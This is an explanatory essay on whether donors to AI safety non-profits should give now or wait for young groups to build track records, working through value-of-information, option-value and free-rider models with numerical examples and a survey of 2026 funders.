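# Should AI safety donors wait for organizations to build track records?

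## The choice between giving now and waiting for results

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Non-profit organizations in the field test models for dangerous behavior, study how models work internally, train researchers and advise governments. Philanthropy pays for much of this work. Many of these organizations are only a few years old, so donors often choose among groups that have had little time to complete projects. Donors can give now, based on a group's plan and the people behind it, or wait for results.

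Suppose a donor has $100,000 to give and is choosing between two AI safety groups. Four people founded the first a year ago, and it has a plausible research plan but has published nothing. The second is eight years old, and other researchers use its papers. The donor has a fair idea of what $100,000 would buy at the older group, but the newer one might do several times as much good with the money, or almost none. The donor can fund either group today, or wait a year and then decide.

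The older group is the donor's fallback, the best established organization the donor would fund if the young one disappointed or closed. A young organization here is one with too little finished work for an outsider to judge it by results, so a group that has spent five years on a single unfinished project still counts as young.

### The argument for waiting

The argument begins with how widely organizations differ in what they achieve per dollar. MacAskill (2019), in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, put the cost of saving a life through a malaria-net charity at about $3,500, and the cost to the US government of saving one more life at home at about $7 million, or 2,000 times as much. Those figures compare different countries and kinds of program, and two AI safety groups working on similar problems may differ far less. But even a threefold difference would make the choice of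 group the most important thing about a $100,000 gift.

A donor learns little about quality from a plan. Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share evaluators and split the cost of grants, says there are very few reliable signs of a good grant, and even fewer that applicants cannot game. Lightcone earns a fee on grants made through the platform, so it has an interest in presenting evaluation as hard. Still, every applicant writes a plan to get money, and a weak team can write a good one. The result is evaluation error, the gap between how good a donor thinks a grantee is and how good it actually is. A donor makes a large evaluation error by expecting the young group to do twice as much good as the older one when it will really do half as much, or by dismissing an excellent group because its founders write badly.

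By waiting, a donor can learn more about a young group from its track record, meaning the observable results it has produced so far, such as research others use, people trained or policies changed. A test for dangerous behavior that two AI companies have adopted would be part of a group's track record, but a plan to develop such a test would not. After a year, the donor can read the young group's papers and ask other researchers whether they rely on them.

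A donor cannot take back a gift, whatever they learn afterwards. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the benefit of being able to choose later. For example, a donor deciding between a young group and an older one could wait for the young group's first paper, and still give to the older group if the paper contains a fatal error.

The argument depends on all four steps. If the groups were nearly equal, or if a year of results looked the same for good and bad groups, the donor would gain nothing by waiting. The gain from waiting is the value of information, which is how much better a decision can be expected to turn out because of something learned before making it. If there is a one-in-three chance that a year of results would move the donor to a better group, the value of information is a third of the extra good that the better group would do. Information that wouldn't change where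 the donor gives has no value for this decision. Estimating the value of waiting a year therefore requires estimating how often the donor would switch and how much each switch would gain.

MacAskill calls one strategy for patient donors "watch then pounce". The donor invests the money, watches for an unusually good opportunity, and fully funds it when it appears. In his simple model, the best gift available today is worth 1. Each year there is a 10% chance that an opportunity worth 2 turns up, and in any year when none does, the best existing gift loses 20% of its value. The chance that such an opportunity appears within seven years is 52%, so waiting is worth about 0.52 × 2, or 1.04, slightly more than giving immediately.

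The margin is small, and the model doesn't include any loss from the seven-year delay. If each year of delay also reduced the good a gift could do by 10%, the strategy would be worth about 0.95 even to a donor willing to wait forever. The model also assumes that somebody else will found the new organization and keep it running until the patient donor notices it.

### The argument for giving now

A new group needs money for salaries and computing time before it can publish anything. If nobody funds it, its founders may take other jobs, leaving donors who were waiting for evidence with none. The closure is also hard to interpret, because the group may have closed because its work was bad or because every donor wanted to see some work first. Donors who wait see results only from the groups that survive, so they never find out what the others would have done.

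The disagreement is largely about whether the information depends on the donor's gift. Exogenous learning is what a donor learns over time whether or not they give. If another foundation already funds the young group, its first paper will appear next year anyway, and the donor can read it without giving. Endogenous learning is what a donor learns only by giving. If the group would close without the donor's $100,000, it will not publish the paper unless the donor gives.

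MacAskill thinks that for almost everyone, knowledge about giving improves independently of their own donations, which is a reason to wait, but he adds that funding a new non-profit can give it the capacity to provide new information. His examples of progress that happens with little or no help from the donor are randomized trials, advances in social science and charity evaluators such as GiveWell, all of which concern methods and whole classes of program. The donor with $100,000 wants to know something about four particular people, and nobody can find it out until someone employs them.

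A small sum may also do more at the beginning than it could later. Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals, gives budgets to individuals called regrantors, who choose grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four people gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, made a $160 million grant. A donor who waited for that much confirmation before giving $100,000 would have added less than a thousandth to the total.

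In October 2023 a regrantor paid $7,200 for five weeks of the researcher Rob Long's time, so that he could study AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund picked the Timaeus and Long cases from among its own grants while appealing for donations. They show that small early gifts sometimes come before large successes, but not how often that happens or whether Timaeus or Long would have found the money elsewhere.

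Before counting investment returns, a delayed gift does less good even if the young group survives. For example, a safety test can change a model's release only if it is ready beforehand. Delay also reduces the good done by the fallback gift, since the older group goes without the $100,000 while the donor waits.

Organizations also need time to grow. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, wrote that Coefficient Giving is speeding up its giving to global health partly because grantees have to make bigger plans, hire staff and expand into new regions before they can absorb much larger sums. That decision was easier than the one AI safety donors face, because GiveWell has studied what works in global health for nearly two decades. Another year of watching would probably add little there, but it could double what an outsider knows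 about an AI safety group with no published work.

### Who funds AI safety in late 2026

Whether the young group will produce results without the donor's help depends on who else might fund it. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder as of November 1, with $1 billion going to catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, draws mainly on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It usually finds grantees through its own research, but in September 2026 it opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of new AI safety organizations, with funding that starts at $200,000.

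The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and this year began organizing them for Moskovitz too. In its main 2026 round, it recommended about $63 million across 115 grants. Manifund is much smaller. It distributed about $7 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of the year.

For years the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place for a new group to apply, with typical grants of $10,000 to $150,000. Its managers stepped back and closed it in August 2026. EA Funds, which housed it, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund and promised to fund early-stage work quickly and tolerate failure. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page of advice for donors, lists the new fund but does not recommend it, because Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it. Giving What We Can had evaluated the old fund in 2023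 and relied on it. Donors who want a specialist to choose among young groups may therefore find that the specialist has no track record either.

Several other institutions give large sums. Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, to give about $250 million this year. Manifund also expects up to about $100 million each from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that also funds other causes, and the Astralis Foundation, which pools money from donors in several countries.

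Individual donors also give, including staff of AI companies, who may soon have far more to give. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

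Some of these donors have fewer organizations to choose from. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that METR, a well-known non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. An executive at one of those companies may therefore be unable to give to METR as a natural fallback.

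### How an individual's position differs from a large funder's

Coefficient Giving has the equivalent of about 75 people working on AI, by Manifund's estimate. They can interview founders, ask for internal documents and make a second grant later, and a few bad choices matter little across a hundred grants. A donor with $100,000 may have only a few evenings for research and one gift to make. Each mistake therefore matters more and is harder to avoid, which is a reason to wait for results or rely on someone else's judgment.

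When a funder of Coefficient's size holds back, many young groups have no other source of money, so much of what it could learn about them depends on its own grants. An individual donor can mostly learn from the results of groups that Coefficient funds, without giving first. A small donor therefore loses less by waiting than a large one does, as long as the group in question has another backer.

A small donor sometimes has an advantage over a professional grantmaker. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because any one grantmaker has limited knowledge outside their own network and expertise. The argument helps Manifund raise money, but the mechanism is plausible. Someone who has worked with a young group's founders knows things that aren't in any plan, so they may judge the group accurately before it has a track record.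 Manifund counts AI company employees among its best regrantors. But Kat Rosqueta, who directs a center on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people absorbed in a demanding technology job tend to have an "ignorance gap" about the issues their gifts address. Both can be true of one person, since an engineer may be an excellent judge of a technical research group but a poor judge of a group that lobbies legislators.

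Donors who doubt their own judgment can delegate the decision. Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund both take money from individuals. For larger donors, Manifund lists the private funds of Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to major donors, which are open to people giving more than $100,000, and Coefficient Giving, which looks for partners who give more than $250,000 a year.

### Investment returns and changes in the donor

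People also hold on to charitable money for reasons that are easy to confuse with waiting for a track record. If the $100,000 earns no interest and the donor's values and judgment never change, any remaining reason to wait must come from what the donor can learn about the groups.

Investment returns matter little when deciding whether to wait. MacAskill calculates that a 7% real return multiplies a sum about 7.5 times over thirty years, but he suspects that the amount of money is the least important part of the timing question, because better opportunities, knowledge or values can change the good a gift does by much more. Returns matter even less over a single year. The donor's $100,000 would grow to $107,000, and choosing a slightly worse grantee would cancel the gain.

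Waiting is riskier for AI company staff, since their money may be in their employer's shares. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years, and one of the people he consulted would have guessed at least 10%. A donor who holds the shares is betting on the company's valuation and learns nothing about any grantee by doing so. A donor who is waiting only to learn more about grantees can sell the shares and put the proceeds in a donor-advised fund, which gives the tax benefit immediately and pays charities later.

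A donor may also wait in the hope of becoming wiser. MacAskill distinguishes changes in values from changes in knowledge. He would defer to his future self if his new values came from careful reflection and argument, but not if, say, a rising income had weakened his sense of obligation. A donor who comes to believe that animal welfare matters more than AI safety will redirect the $100,000 regardless of what the young group has published. Judgment can improve too, but waiting has no clear advantage here, because donors learn partly by making grants. A grant gives them a reason to read the papers and question the founders, and it can give them access to organizations that would otherwise have no time for them.

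## Calculating what a year of waiting is worth

A donor can estimate the value of waiting a year from a few guesses: how likely the young group is to be good, how much better than the fallback it would be if so, and how reliably a year of results separates good groups from bad ones. Decision theory provides the method for combining them. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (2000; first published 1961) applied the theory of utility and subjective probability to sampling, where people often have to decide whether more data would be worth their cost. In *Information Value Theory*, Howard (1966) stressed that the importance of an uncertainty depends on what the decision maker stands to gain or lose as well as on the probabilities.

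Suppose a donor has one gift to make. There is a 30% chance that the young group is strong, in which case the gift does 10 units of good, and a 70% chance that the group is weak and the gift does nothing. The same gift to the fallback does 2.5 units for certain. A donor who has to decide today should choose the young group, despite the 70% chance of achieving nothing, because the expected good is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, which is more than 2.5.

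### Perfect information

Suppose the donor could learn for certain, immediately and for free, whether the young group is strong. In the 30% of cases where it is, the donor would fund it and do 10 units of good, and in the other 70% would choose the fallback and do 2.5. The average is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 4.75 units, so perfect information is worth 4.75 − 3 = 1.75 units.

In general, let V be the good a gift would do at the young group, which is uncertain, and F the good it would do at the fallback. E[ ] stands for an average weighted by probability, and max( ) for the larger of two numbers. Then:

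Value of perfect information = E[max(V, F)] − max(E[V], F)

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. An informed donor learns V before picking the larger number, while an uninformed donor has to make one choice by comparing averages.

Real evidence can't be worth more than perfect information, so it is worth at most 1.75 units. If a year's delay would reduce the good the gift could do by more than 37%, waiting would not be worthwhile even for perfect information about the young group, because 63% of 4.75 is less than 3.

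### A year's track record

A real track record is less reliable, because some strong groups have little to show after a year and some weak ones publish an impressive paper. Suppose 80% of strong groups and 30% of weak ones have a good record after a year.

Of 100 young groups like the one in the example, 30 would be strong and 70 weak. Of these, 24 of the strong groups and 21 of the weak ones would have good records. So 24 of the 45 groups with good records, or 53%, would be strong. A gift to one of these 45 does 5.33 units of good on average, so the donor should make it. Only six of the 55 groups with poor records would be strong, and a gift to one of them does 1.09 units on average, so the donor should switch to the fallback.

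Waiting yields 0.45 × 5.33 + 0.55 × 2.5 = 3.775 units. The record is worth 0.775 units, or 44% of what perfect information would be worth. If R is the record, the general formula is:

Value of imperfect information = E[max(E[V given R], F)] − max(E[V], F)

The donor never learns V itself, only a better average for it.

Now suppose that 60% of strong groups and 50% of weak ones have a good record. Of the 47 groups with a poor record, 12 are strong, so a gift to one of the 47 does 2.55 units of good on average, slightly more than the fallback's 2.5. The donor therefore funds the young group whatever its record and does 3 units of good on average, the same as without a record. The information is worth nothing, even though good records are more common among strong groups. If only 40% of weak groups had a good record, a poor record would lead the donor to choose the fallback, but the gain would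 be only 0.15 units.

A donor's starting opinion matters as much as the quality of the record. With the original 80% and 30%, a donor who gives the young group less than about an 11% chance of being strong would choose the fallback even after a good record, and a donor who gives it more than about 54% would fund it even after a poor one. Neither should wait, because the record would not change their decision. The record is most valuable to a donor who puts the chance at exactly 25%, because that donor has no preference between the two groups, so any evidence can decide the choice.

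Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, studied the same pattern when the uncertain option can take any value along a bell curve. His formula for someone who is neutral about risk is:

Value of information = σρ[φ(c/ρ) − (c/ρ)Φ(−c/ρ)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the uncertain option's value, ρ is the correlation between the evidence and that value, and c is the gap between the two options' expected values, in standard deviations. φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Setting ρ to 1 gives the value of perfect information.

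In Bickel's example, an oil company is deciding whether to drill a well with an expected profit of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. A seismic survey whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's value is worth only 21% of that, or about $0.84 million, because the company already leans toward drilling and a mediocre survey seldom produces a result bad enough to change its mind. If the survey costs $2 million, the correlation would have to be above 0.7 to make it worth buying.

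The track record in the donor's case has a correlation with quality of about 0.46, slightly lower than the survey's, yet it is worth 44% of perfect information because the donor is closer to indifference. The gap between 3 and 2.5 units is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation for the oil company. In Bickel's model, even a weak signal has some small value, because a signal that follows a bell curve is occasionally extreme. Real track records probably have extremes too, such as a first paper that everyone in the field adopts or one with invented data, and these could change a donor's mind even if ordinary papers could not.

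A second year of waiting adds much less than the first. If the group produces another record that is equally informative and independent of the first, the yield rises only from 3.775 to 3.783 units. A second good record doesn't change the donor's choice. One good record and one poor one leave a 24.6% chance that the group is strong, so the donor switches to the fallback but gains almost nothing. The gain is unusually small because 24.6% is so close to the 25% at which the donor is indifferent, but even when it is larger, the case for waiting one year doesn't automatically justify waiting another.

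### Gifts that cannot be taken back

Waiting has option value only because the donor cannot take a gift back. Economists first calculated that value for decisions about land.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines whether to develop a natural area when development is permanent but preserved land can still be developed later. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. It shows that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral about risk. The donor who compares 3 with 2.5 and gives immediately is making the same mistake, unless waiting would substantially reduce the good the donation does.

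Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, set the land problem out in two periods. Let P and D be the later benefits of preserving and developing the land, both uncertain today. If the owner leaves the land alone in the first period and learns P and D before the second, the option value is:

Option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This is the same formula as for perfect information, except that the second alternative is now uncertain too. The value it gives can never be negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. But the owner gets this value only by leaving the land undeveloped in the first period, and the formula leaves out whatever the owner loses during that period by doing so.

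Dixit and Pindyck made a similar argument about business investment in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and Fisher proved that their option value has the same form. He pointed out that the option to postpone has value only because the investor expects to learn something while waiting.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example in which waiting is better than making an investment that already looks profitable. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so the expected profit from building now is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is worth $386 today. The ability to wait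 is worth the difference, $86, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

The answer depends on the factory's price. If it cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the sales lost by waiting would outweigh the chance to avoid a mistake. Pindyck also noted that a firm cannot always wait, because a competitor may take the market or a patent may expire. For a donor, the equivalent risk is that the young group closes.

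The donor's position is closer to the landowner's than to the firm's. A firm that decides not to build earns nothing, but preserved land still has value, and so does the donor's fallback gift. A better fallback reduces what the donor loses by rejecting the young group, but increases the loss from each year the money sits idle.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) reports simulations in which it could be best to delay an irreversible investment until its benefits were twice its cost. That rule doesn't carry over to a donor. In the paper's model, benefits and costs keep changing at random, so there is always something new to learn. But the young group in the example is either strong or weak from the beginning, and the donor learns most of what they can about it in the first year.

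Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, wrote that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for postponing. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, made a stronger claim, summarizing the 1974 results as showing that someone with an all-or-nothing choice should delay even if waiting has a cost. This is too strong as a general rule, since Pindyck's firm should build at once if the factory costs $600.

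Fisher and Hanemann also identified the assumption that matters most to a donor. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information about the consequences of development arrives over time whether or not anybody develops the land. They called this "independent learning", which is another name for exogenous learning. Pindyck's firm learns this way too, because it can read next year's widget price in the newspaper without owning a factory. A donor watching a young group with no other backer can't learn this way, because the group needs the donor's money to build a track record.

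Most donors can also divide a gift, which the all-or-nothing models don't allow. Narain and colleagues concluded that the advice to stay flexible usually still holds when choices come in degrees, and they thought the exceptions were probably unimportant in practice. In the example, giving half now and holding back the other half yields the average of 3 and 3.775, which is worse than holding back everything. Splitting the gift does better only if the first half changes what happens next, for instance by keeping the group open, which is the principle behind staged grants.

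### Adding the cost of delay and the risk of closure

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the rule that connects these models, which is that an investor should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The example can now include both the cost of deferring and the value of that information.

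Suppose a gift made a year late does 10% less good, whichever group receives it. Waiting then yields 0.9 × 3.775, or about 3.4 units, which is still more than the 3 units from giving now. If the loss is 25%, waiting yields 2.83 units, so the donor should give now. The two options are equal at a loss of 1 − 3/3.775, or about 20%. This break-even loss is much smaller when track records are less informative. If 60% of strong groups and 40% of weak ones have a good record, a loss of just 5% cancels the benefit of waiting.

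The young group may also close before the donor decides. Let s be the probability that it survives the year without this gift, because it has savings or another backer. If it closes, the donor gives to the fallback. With no loss from delay, waiting yields:

s × 3.775 + (1 − s) × 2.5 = 2.5 + 1.275s

This exceeds 3 only if s is above about 0.39. If delay also destroys 10% of the gift's value, s has to be above about 0.65. The two costs add up quickly:

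| Good lost through a year's delay | Chance of survival above which waiting wins |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 5% | 52% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 15% | 81% |
| 20% | 98% |

For a group that already has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, s is close to 1, and an individual donor can reasonably wait if the loss from delay is modest. For a group with no other prospects, s is close to 0. Waiting then yields at most about 2.5 units, the same as choosing the fallback today, and better-quality track records would not change that. For groups between these extremes, the decision depends on how often unfunded groups close, which has to be estimated from survival data.

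Better records help only if the organization survives long enough to produce them. If delay causes no loss, perfect information after a year lowers the chance of survival needed to justify waiting from 39% to 22%. With a 10% loss from delay, the required chance falls from 65% to 37%.

### When the assumptions fail

These break-even points assume that strong and weak groups are equally likely to survive without the gift. Suppose instead that half of all young groups survive, but 71% of strong ones do and only 41% of weak ones, perhaps because other funders can recognize a strong team. If nothing is lost by delay, waiting then yields 3.56 units, compared with 3.14 if survival were unrelated to quality, because more of the weak groups close before the donor spends anything.

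In a more extreme case, survival alone can be the best evidence. If every strong group survived and only 30% of weak ones did, the donor should fund any survivor, even one with a poor record, and waiting would yield 4.225 units.

Strong groups could also be more likely to close than weak ones. Their founders may have the best job offers and leave first when money runs short, while a weak team with nowhere else to go keeps working for low pay. If 29% of strong groups and 59% of weak ones survive, overall survival is still 50%, but waiting yields only 2.71 units and the donor should give now. The donor therefore needs to know which groups close as well as the overall survival rate.

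The example also assumes that, apart from the general loss from delay, a gift to the young group does as much good next year as it does today. Early money may do more. If a strong group gets 10 units of good from a gift today but only 6 from the same gift next year, waiting yields 2.8 units, even if the fallback can use late money just as well. Waiting breaks even if the later gift does about 6.8 units of good. A late gift could do less good if the group's record has attracted other donors and the gift only replaces their money.

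A gift that prevents a closure can have an even larger effect. Suppose that keeping a strong group alive leads to another 10 units of good in later years, which nobody else would have done. With no loss from delay, waiting is then better only if the chance of survival is above 82%, up from 39%. If the original 10 units for a strong group cover only the first year's research, the calculation makes waiting look better than it is.

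A gift can also achieve less if it comes early, because a new group may be unable to hire quickly enough to use all of it. If a strong group would get only 8 units from the gift this year but 10 next year, giving immediately is worth 2.4 units on average, slightly less than the fallback's 2.5. The fallback is then the best alternative to waiting, and waiting is better unless delay destroys more than about a third of the gift's value.

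The value of waiting also depends on the donor's attitude to risk. The example treats a 30% chance of 10 units as equal to 3 units for certain, but some donors would prefer the certain 3 because they dislike the risk of achieving nothing. When Bickel made his oil company risk-averse, the value of the seismic survey rose from $0.84 million to $1.26 million. A cautious donor who leans toward the young group may likewise value a year's record at more than 0.775 units. Caution lowers the record's value for a donor who already prefers the fallback, because it makes the young group even less attractive and the record less likely to change the donor's choice.

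### When the young group looks better than it is

The 30% at the start of the example is an estimate, and it is likely to be too high if the donor picked the most impressive group from a long list. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if a donor's estimates are right on average, the top-ranked option is disproportionately likely to be one the donor has overestimated.

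The simplest case in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options that are all truly worth 0. Someone estimates each one separately, with errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, and then chooses the option with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.85 too high. With 30 options, it is about 2 too high.

The problem shrinks when the options really differ, but it does not disappear. If each of the three options is truly one standard deviation better than the next, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average. Smith and Winkler's original paper put this disappointment at 0.22 because of a simulation error, which they corrected in 2007. At a separation of two standard deviations, the chooser picks the best option 92% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.21.

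If three groups are equally good, a donor who overrates one and funds it may be disappointed but has lost nothing. Overrating does harm when the donor compares a young group with an established one. The donor knows less about young groups, so estimates for them have larger errors, and a young group is more likely to come first by mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and combine it with what the donor would have expected beforehand. In the simplest version, where quality and errors both follow bell curves, the donor takes a weighted average of the estimate and the value of a typical group. The weight on the estimate is:

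Weight = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

Suppose a typical young group is worth 2 units, and a donor who has read one group's plan estimates that it is worth 7. If the donor's errors are twice as spread out as the real differences between groups, the estimate gets a weight of 0.2, and the donor should expect 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3 units. If a year of results reduces the errors until they are as spread out as the real differences, the weight rises to 0.5. If the estimate is still 7, the donor should then expect 4.5 units. The inputs are hard to choose because a donor rarely knows how good a typical young AI safety group is, or how far wrong their own past estimates were, unless somebody has gone back to check old grants.

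Overconfidence increases the gain from waiting. Suppose the donor believes the young group has a 30% chance of being strong when the evidence justifies only 20%. An immediate gift to the group would do 2 units of good on average, not the 3 the donor expects, and less than the fallback would do. If the donor instead waits and follows the track record, the gift does 3.1 units of good. That is 1.1 more than the immediate gift, so waiting would be worthwhile even if delay destroyed a third of the gift's value.

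A donor can get part of that gain without waiting. A donor who corrected the estimate to 20% today would choose the fallback and do 2.5 units of good. Waiting would then add only 0.6 units, and a delay that destroyed a fifth of the gift's value would cancel that benefit.

The same bias affects donors who wait. A donor who looks at the first-year results of 30 young groups and funds the most impressive will, on average, pick a group that was lucky as well as good. The error is smaller because results are better evidence than plans, but the donor should still expect the group's next year of work to fall somewhat short of its first-year results.

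## What happens when every donor waits for someone else

A donor who waits a year to see a young group's track record relies on someone else to fund the group for that year. Any paper the group publishes is what economists call a public good, because all donors can use it at once, including those who didn't pay for it. The donor who funds the group first may have to make a gift that looks worse than the fallback at the time, while the others use the results to choose better a year later. Each donor therefore has a reason to hope that another will go first, but if they all wait, there will be no track record to learn from.

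### Two donors and one young group

Suppose donors A and B each make one gift this year and one next year, and both think a young group has a 20% chance of being strong. As before, a gift does 10 units of good at a strong group, nothing at a weak one and 2.5 at the fallback. A gift to the young group this year is worth 2 units on average, half a unit less than a gift to the fallback.

The group will close unless somebody funds it this year. If it survives, its track record will be as reliable as in the earlier example, so a donor who uses that record to decide next year will do 3.1 units of good on average, compared with 2.5 without the record.

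A donor acting alone would fund the young group, because losing 0.5 units this year to gain 0.6 next year gives a total of 5.1 units, against 5 from choosing the fallback twice. With two donors, the totals depend on what each does this year:

| This year's choices | Good done by A's gifts | Good done by B's gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Both fund the young group | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Only A funds it | 5.1 | 5.6 |
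| Only B funds it | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Neither funds it | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each donor would fund the group if the other were certain not to, but would rather go second. If they can't find out each other's plans and both reason the same way, each will fund the group with a probability of one in six, the point at which funding and holding back look equally good. There is then a 69% chance that neither funds it, so the group will probably close, even though either donor would certainly have funded it if the other didn't exist.

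More donors make this worse. With ten donors, the chance that nobody funds the group rises to 82%, even though its record would now improve ten gifts and the first donor would still lose only 0.5 units.

Donors who act separately also reject groups that they should try together. A lone donor should fund a group like this one only if it has at least a 19.4% chance of being strong. If donors add up their gains, the minimum falls to 17% for two donors and 12.9% for ten.

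*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) describes the same temptation when two players take turns. Suppose one more experiment is worth doing but costs more than it immediately returns. If the first player passes, nothing has changed, so the second player still has a reason to run it. The first player then learns as much as if they had run it themselves, without paying for it.

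### Free-riding among experimenters

Economists usually study this problem with a "two-armed bandit", an imaginary slot machine with one arm that pays a known amount and another whose quality is unknown. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extended the problem to many players who can learn from one another, and found two opposing effects. Players experiment less because they can free-ride on others' results. But the prospect of others experimenting later also encourages them to start sooner, because their early results bring those experiments forward.

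For a donor, this encouragement effect could mean paying for a first paper that is promising but inconclusive. If the paper persuades Coefficient Giving to fund a larger study, the first donor learns from that study too.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied a simpler case in which a bad risky arm never pays and a good one pays out at random times. The first payout proves that the arm is good. The longer the players go without one, the more pessimistic they become, until they give up. If N players cooperate, they should stop when the chance that the arm is good falls to:

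Stopping point = μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs)

Here s is what the safe arm yields per year, g is what a good risky arm yields per year on average, and μ is the yearly discount rate divided by the yearly rate of breakthroughs on a good risky arm.

Suppose the risky arm is a research agenda worth 10 units a year if it works, and the safe arm is a fallback worth 2.5. One donor's funding for a good agenda produces a breakthrough every ten years on average, and donors discount future benefits by 10% a year, so μ is 1. A lone donor should give up when the chance that the agenda works falls to 14.3%. Ten cooperating donors should continue until it falls to 2.9%, because all ten would benefit from a success. If the chance starts at 30%, the lone donor should pay for about 9.4 years of work without a breakthrough, and the ten cooperating donors should pay for about 26.5 donor-years in total.

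In the equilibrium where all donors behave alike, however, ten donors stop at 14.3%, just as a single donor would. The total amount of experimentation is the same regardless of how many take part. There is no encouragement effect, because only a breakthrough would persuade others to join in, and after a breakthrough the first donor has nothing left to learn.

Keller and colleagues also found equilibria in which some players pioneer while others free-ride. Information arrives faster when players share the pioneering more equally. If they keep swapping roles after smaller and smaller steps, they can produce almost the ideal amount of information, though still too slowly. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) showed that many such games have fully efficient equilibria if players can respond to how others behaved earlier. Donors who deal with one another every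 year could do something similar by taking turns making first grants and refusing to go first again for anyone who never takes a turn.

### Waiting to see who else gives

Donors also look to each other for opinions. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investors who each have private information that the others can infer only from whether they invest. Lecture notes from Ohio State University illustrate the model with a recession in which some firms notice a promising opportunity. The more firms that notice one, the more likely it is that the economy has recovered. A firm's profit doesn't depend on who else invests, so it watches the others only for information.

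A firm that invests immediately expects a profit of V. A firm that waits one period can see how many others invest and then go ahead only if the prospects still look good, for an expected profit of W before allowing for the delay. W increases with the probability that the others will invest immediately, since their choices then reveal more. If they were all certain to invest, a firm might do best to wait. If they were all certain to wait, it would learn nothing by waiting too. Between these extremes, each firm invests with a probability that makes the two choices equally good:

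V = δW

where δ is the fraction of the profit that is left after one period's delay.

The firms therefore expect V, the same as if they couldn't see each other, because the losses from delay cancel the whole benefit of learning from others. Likewise, each of the two donors above expects 5.1 units, which is what either would have achieved alone.

Adding firms to a large market doesn't speed up investment, because the extra firms wait. With very many firms, investment stays low for a time and then either surges or collapses. It can collapse even when the opportunity is good, because each firm takes the others' hesitation as bad news. Donors who privately admire a young group's founders could make the same mistake if each waits for someone else to give, takes the lack of donations as a warning, and looks elsewhere.

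### How donors differ from investors

These models assume that players care only about their own payoffs, but donors may care about the total good done, whoever's gift achieves it. Donor A would then count B's gain of 0.6 units as well, and would fund the young group if B wasn't going to. But if neither knows the other's plans, each should fund the group with a probability of about 58%, which leaves a 17% chance that neither does. Telling each other their plans would solve this problem.

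Donors who share the same research can still have a reason to wait for each other to give first. In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* (2014), two donors are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Either can give elsewhere after learning that the other plans to fill it, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell wrote that it had faced intense versions of this problem that year. Those cases concerned who would fund charities it had already studied, so the donors weren't waiting for new information, but they had the same incentive to go second.

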